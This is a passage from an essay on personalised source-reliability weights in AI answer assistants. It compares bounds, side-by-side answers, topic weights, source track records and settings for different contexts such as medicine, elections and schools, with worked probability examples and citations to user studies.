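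An assistant could also learn a user's judgments and apply them to new material. Jahanbakhsh, Katsis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Use of Personalized AI for Identifying Misinformation on Social Media*, trained a model for each participant to predict which tweets about COVID-19 that person would consider accurate. Participants' judgments matched the predictions 65.6% of the time when the predictions were hidden and 74.7% when they were visible, and the gap grew as people used the system for longer.

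Participants knew the model was only guessing their opinions, yet its guesses still influenced them. Everyone did the part where the guesses were visible last, so tiredness may explain some of the difference. The influence disappeared on tweets where people wrote down their reasons. But they could mostly choose which tweets to explain, and they tended to choose those they felt confident about, so the writing may not have caused the influence to disappear.

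An assistant that infers source weights from a few choices could have the same effect. A voter who has rated three outlets might see the assistant's guesses for 30 more and gradually accept them as their own opinions. One participant complained that such a system would reflect what felt right: "the AI will cater to that, and I don't necessarily want that."

### Display preferences only

The simplest limit is to let users set only display preferences. The assistant would reach its answer under the default weights, then use the user's settings to choose and order the links it shows.

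The links could still mislead users. Participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) saw sources as proof of an AI system's claims, and several took them as a sign that the system had gathered supporting evidence. Multiple links from one station might therefore make an answer look better supported than it is, especially if the linked pages disagree with it.

This limit also wastes useful knowledge. The harbour master who checked 20 stories from a local news site could have its links shown first, but she couldn't make its reports count for more. Trustnet's filters were also display preferences. The field study showed that people could use them, but it didn't show that they became better informed.

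### Evidential weights within bounds

A bound limits how much a user's setting can change the conclusion. In the earlier example, outlets A and B report that the EU has made a written offer, and C denies it. The voter distrusts C and lowers its reliability from 0.9 to 0.6. The table shows the effect of two possible bounds.

| Limit on the voter's setting | Reliability used for C | Probability of an offer |
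|---|---|---|
| Default weights only | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| No limit | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Reliability may fall by at most 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Likelihood ratio may fall by at most half | 0.82 | 0.67 |

The last rule is better, because lowering an outlet's assumed accuracy by 0.1 would cut the likelihood ratio from 9 to 4 for C, but from 99 to about 8 for an outlet that is right 99% of the time. If users can at most halve or double a likelihood ratio, no single setting can change the odds of an answer by more than a factor of two. Someone who favoured C as strongly as the rule allowed would get a probability of 0.34, and two voters who disagreed only about C would both get probabilities between 0.34 and 0.67. Users also shouldn't be able to lower a likelihood ratio below 1, the point at which the assistant ignores the outlet.

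However, a cap on each source does little to limit the total change if users can adjust many sources. A voter who halved C's likelihood ratio and doubled A's and B's would get a probability of 0.89, more than the 0.86 from the unlimited change to C alone. With ten outlets, doubling or halving each ratio could multiply the odds by about a thousand. The developer would therefore also need to cap the total effect. If the user's settings together could change the odds by at most a factor of three, this voter would get 0.76.

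Bounds on the weights users can set reduce the harm from mistakes, flattery and influencers who tell followers what to trust, but they also restrict users who are right. Bounds only work if the assistant calculates with the weights or has passed tests of how closely it follows them. Nguyen and colleagues' sliders ran from low to high, so their results can't show whether a narrower range would have helped.

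### Both answers, side by side

An assistant could show how the user's weights change the result instead of limiting them. It might tell the voter, "With the default weights, the evidence for a written offer is evenly balanced, at about 51%. With your lower weight for C, it is about 86%." The voter keeps full control and can see that the higher figure comes from their own weighting, not from independent support.

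Producing two answers roughly doubles the assistant's computation. If the voter has blocked an outlet before the reading step, the assistant also needs a second search to find what the default answer would have used. Small differences between the answers may be due to chance, as with You.com's regenerated answers. The assistant could skip the comparison when both answers reach the same conclusion.

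People might also believe whichever answer they prefer. Łajewska and Balog came close to testing this in *Trust Me on This* (2026). They showed people two AI answers of different quality and asked which was more trustworthy. Explanations, such as where the information came from, helped people pick the better one. But people also favoured answers that were clear, practical or in line with what they already knew. The default answer should therefore be as clear and detailed as the personalised one, and both should include the evidence on which they differ.

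A shorter version is a note that appears only when the answer depends on one weight. To check for this, the assistant would reset each of the user's weights to its default in turn and see whether the conclusion changed. In this case it could say, "This answer depends on your setting for C. Without it, the evidence is evenly balanced." The note is easier to read than two full answers and shows the voter which setting to reconsider.

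But the note can miss the combined effect of several settings. Suppose the assistant calls a claim "likely" above 75%, and the voter has halved C's likelihood ratio and doubled A's and B's. Resetting any one of these lowers the probability only from 89% to 81%, so the claim stays "likely" and no note appears. Resetting all three lowers it to 51%. The assistant should therefore also test what happens when all the user's weights are reset together.

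### Weights by topic

People want different assessors for different subjects. Jahanbakhsh and Karger (2024), in *A Browser Extension for in-place Signaling and Assessment of Misinformation*, gave 32 people a tool that showed other users' accuracy assessments beside web links. When 25 of them answered a follow-up survey, 17 wanted assessments of health content from professionals such as medical specialists, and only one mentioned journalists. On foreign affairs, eight mentioned journalists and seven mentioned other users, such as people who live in the country concerned.

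Separate weights for each topic keep a user's preference for a source from applying to subjects where it makes no sense. A user could trust a fishing newspaper on catch quotas without also trusting it on vaccines. Users would have more settings to manage, but they could set a few and leave the rest at their defaults.

Deciding which topic a question belongs to is harder. Whether schools should require vaccination is a political question, but the answer depends partly on how safe the vaccine is. If the assistant applied the user's political weights to the whole question, its answer about vaccine safety could come from a partisan website. The assistant would need to split the question into separate claims first. Topic weights also make it easier for users to trust an outlet only where it agrees with them, so they work best with a side-by-side answer.

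### Reminders of a source's record

An assistant could show an outlet's record when a user changes that outlet's weight. If a voter raised Útvarp Saga to the maximum, the assistant might report how many of the station's checkable claims about the EU had turned out to be true. The voter could still make the change. Nguyen and colleagues' tool had a simple version of this, with a page for each source that listed its articles and whether the claims they covered were true.

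Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes such records for public figures and organisations. The system would work roughly as follows:

1. Collect the person's or organisation's past public statements.
2. Pick out specific claims and sort them into facts, predictions and promises.
3. Use a language model to check facts against primary sources, predictions against later events, and promises against what was done.
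4. Combine the results into a rating for each type of claim, with a warning for bad records, and let users inspect and adjust the method.

Such a record could show that a politician is reliable on one subject and regularly overpromises on another. Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars, which is affordable if many readers share the result. It also proposes tracing claims back to their original evidence, which would help an assistant spot copied reports. However, a model's errors could build up along a long chain.

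Forethought's best guess is to let users specify which sources the system should trust when it checks claims on controversial subjects. This would undermine the reminder, because if the voter chose Útvarp Saga to judge claims about the EU, the station's record would look excellent. It would be better to count only claims on which both sides eventually agreed, such as whether a minister resigned, even if that leaves fewer claims.

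Forethought also expects problems with vague claims, lawsuits, and sources that game the system by saying only dull things or deleting old mistakes. Trustnet dealt with the deletion of mistakes among its own users by keeping earlier versions of their assessments public.

A rating can also reassure people without making them better judges. *WebTrust* (Chandra, El Filali and colleagues, 2025) describes a search engine that shows a reliability score for each result. Of the 53 people who tried it, 70% gave it four or five stars out of five for overall satisfaction. The researchers did not test whether the scores helped people judge claims correctly, and acknowledge that the underlying labels gave every BBC article the same 0.9. A reminder such as "18 of 20 checked claims were right" would be more useful, because it also shows how much evidence there is.

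### Expiry of old settings

Settings could expire, since outlets change and people forget what they chose. Low weights in particular can hide the evidence that would justify raising them. When Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon let their source weights adjust to simulated feedback, a type of source that never reached the top five results got no update. Similarly, a voter who blocks an outlet after one bad story will never see in the assistant's answers whether the outlet has improved.

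One option is to let each weight drift slowly back to its default. But if C's likelihood ratio drifted halfway from the voter's 1.5 to the default of 9 on a log scale, the probability of an offer would fall from 0.86 to 0.72 without any new evidence. The voter, who had changed nothing, might think the drop reflected new evidence.

The assistant should ask, perhaps once a year or when an outlet changes owner, whether the user wants to keep a setting. The prompt could include the outlet's recent record. Too many prompts would teach people to click "keep" without reading, so the assistant should ask only about weights that have recently changed an answer. A researcher who has carefully weighted a collection of old documents needs no reminders, because the documents won't change.

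### Ready-made sets from rival rating bodies

Under the middleware approach, users would load a set of weights from a rating body, university or newspaper instead of rating dozens of outlets themselves. But they may choose a set because it favours their side, and a set covering thousands of outlets can contain many judgments they would reject if they noticed them.

The sets also need a common scale, so somebody has to convert each body's scores into likelihood ratios. The developer could then test every set on the same settled claims and publish the results, so users can compare them. Users could easily spot a set that made answers much less accurate, even if some people still wanted it.

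People who use only one set could also learn where it differs from competing sets. Jahanbakhsh, Zhang and Karger (2022), in *Surfacing Trust, Assessment, and Provenance for Better News Sharing*, suggest that when most of a user's friends consider an article true and one considers it false, the system could highlight the one who disagrees. An assistant could similarly mention that three rating bodies rate an outlet highly but a fourth does not.

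### Where the limits should differ

The right limit depends on how much the user knows, who else will read the answer and how much harm a mistake could do. The table lists suggested starting points for five settings.

| Setting | Who chooses the weights | Limit on evidential weights | What the answer should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional with a specialist corpus | The professional | Almost none | Which documents it relied on |
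| Medical advice | The patient | A tight cap on the total effect | The default conclusion first |
| Election questions | The voter | The same bounds for every outlet, with a low ceiling for unknown sites | Both answers |
| School | The teacher, or pupils during exercises | None in exercises, default weights otherwise | Both answers in exercises |
| Religious community | The community | None on doctrine, default weights on other facts | Whose teaching it follows |

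A historian studying a bishop's letters needs an assistant that will rely on them completely. She knows the letters better than the developer does, so a limit on how much weight she can give them would only hinder her. If she shares the result, the description of her sources should stay attached to the text.

Medical advice needs tighter limits because an answer can lead someone to stop taking a drug. For example, the woman who half trusts company-funded trials has settings that lower the probability that a drug works from 0.80 to 0.46. If her settings could change the odds by at most a factor of two, the assistant would say 0.67. Her rule was reasonable, so the limit would be a loss for her, but she could still see the 0.46 as a labelled comparison. Many patients might accept such a limit, since most of Jahanbakhsh and Karger's participants wanted medical professionals to judge health content.

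In an election, the bounds could become a political issue. If the developer let voters discount left-wing outlets more than right-wing ones, it would be taking a side, so every outlet should have the same range. The low ceiling for unknown sites guards against pages made to fool assistants. Einarsson and colleagues mention a journalist who put an invented claim on a personal page and saw mainstream assistants repeat it as fact within a day. The ceiling would also limit the weight of the harbour master's local site until somebody had checked its record.

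Schools have a reason to let pupils set weights badly, because experimenting with them may teach pupils to evaluate evidence. Nguyen and colleagues hoped their tool would teach this, and they suggest that two people who disagree could enter each other's assumptions to find where they differ. A class could do this with the three outlets' reports, predicting how each change would affect the answer before seeing it. For ordinary homework, pupils would use the default weights, because they may not yet know enough to notice a bad answer.

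For a religious community's assistant, the boundary between doctrine and other facts matters most. When Jahanbakhsh and Karger asked participants whose assessments they wanted on spiritual content, six mentioned professionals such as pastors, some from particular denominations, and five mentioned other users, such as religious people. An assistant can follow a congregation's chosen teachers on baptism but not on medicines, particularly because the member who asks may not have chosen the settings.

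### Who sets the bounds?

Critics can object that bounds hand the decision back to the developer, who would choose C's default of 0.9 and the factor of two. A user who distrusts the developer has no reason to accept either. If an owner who liked C's politics raised its default to 0.99, the probability of an offer would fall to 0.09. A voter who could only halve C's likelihood ratio would raise that probability to just 0.16, so the bound would keep the voter from undoing the owner's interference. A voter with no limit could still set C to 0.6 and get 0.86.

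The best reply is that a bound requires less precision from the developer than a fixed weight. The developer only has to be roughly right to allow weights for C from about 0.82 to 0.95, but has to be right about the exact number to fix it at 0.9. The bound also needs to apply only to what the assistant asserts as its own conclusion. Users could still ask what would follow if C were worthless, and the assistant could answer "about 90%" if it stated that assumption.

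This reply works only if people outside the company can check the defaults. The developer could publish the defaults and bounds, or use the middle of several independent ratings as the default, so that its owner couldn't quietly move the range. Even then, some users will be right to want weights outside the bounds. If C had invented its stories, the correct answer would be about 0.90, but a voter held to the factor of two would get 0.67. That voter needs a way to submit the evidence against C, and if it holds up, the developer should change the default for everyone.
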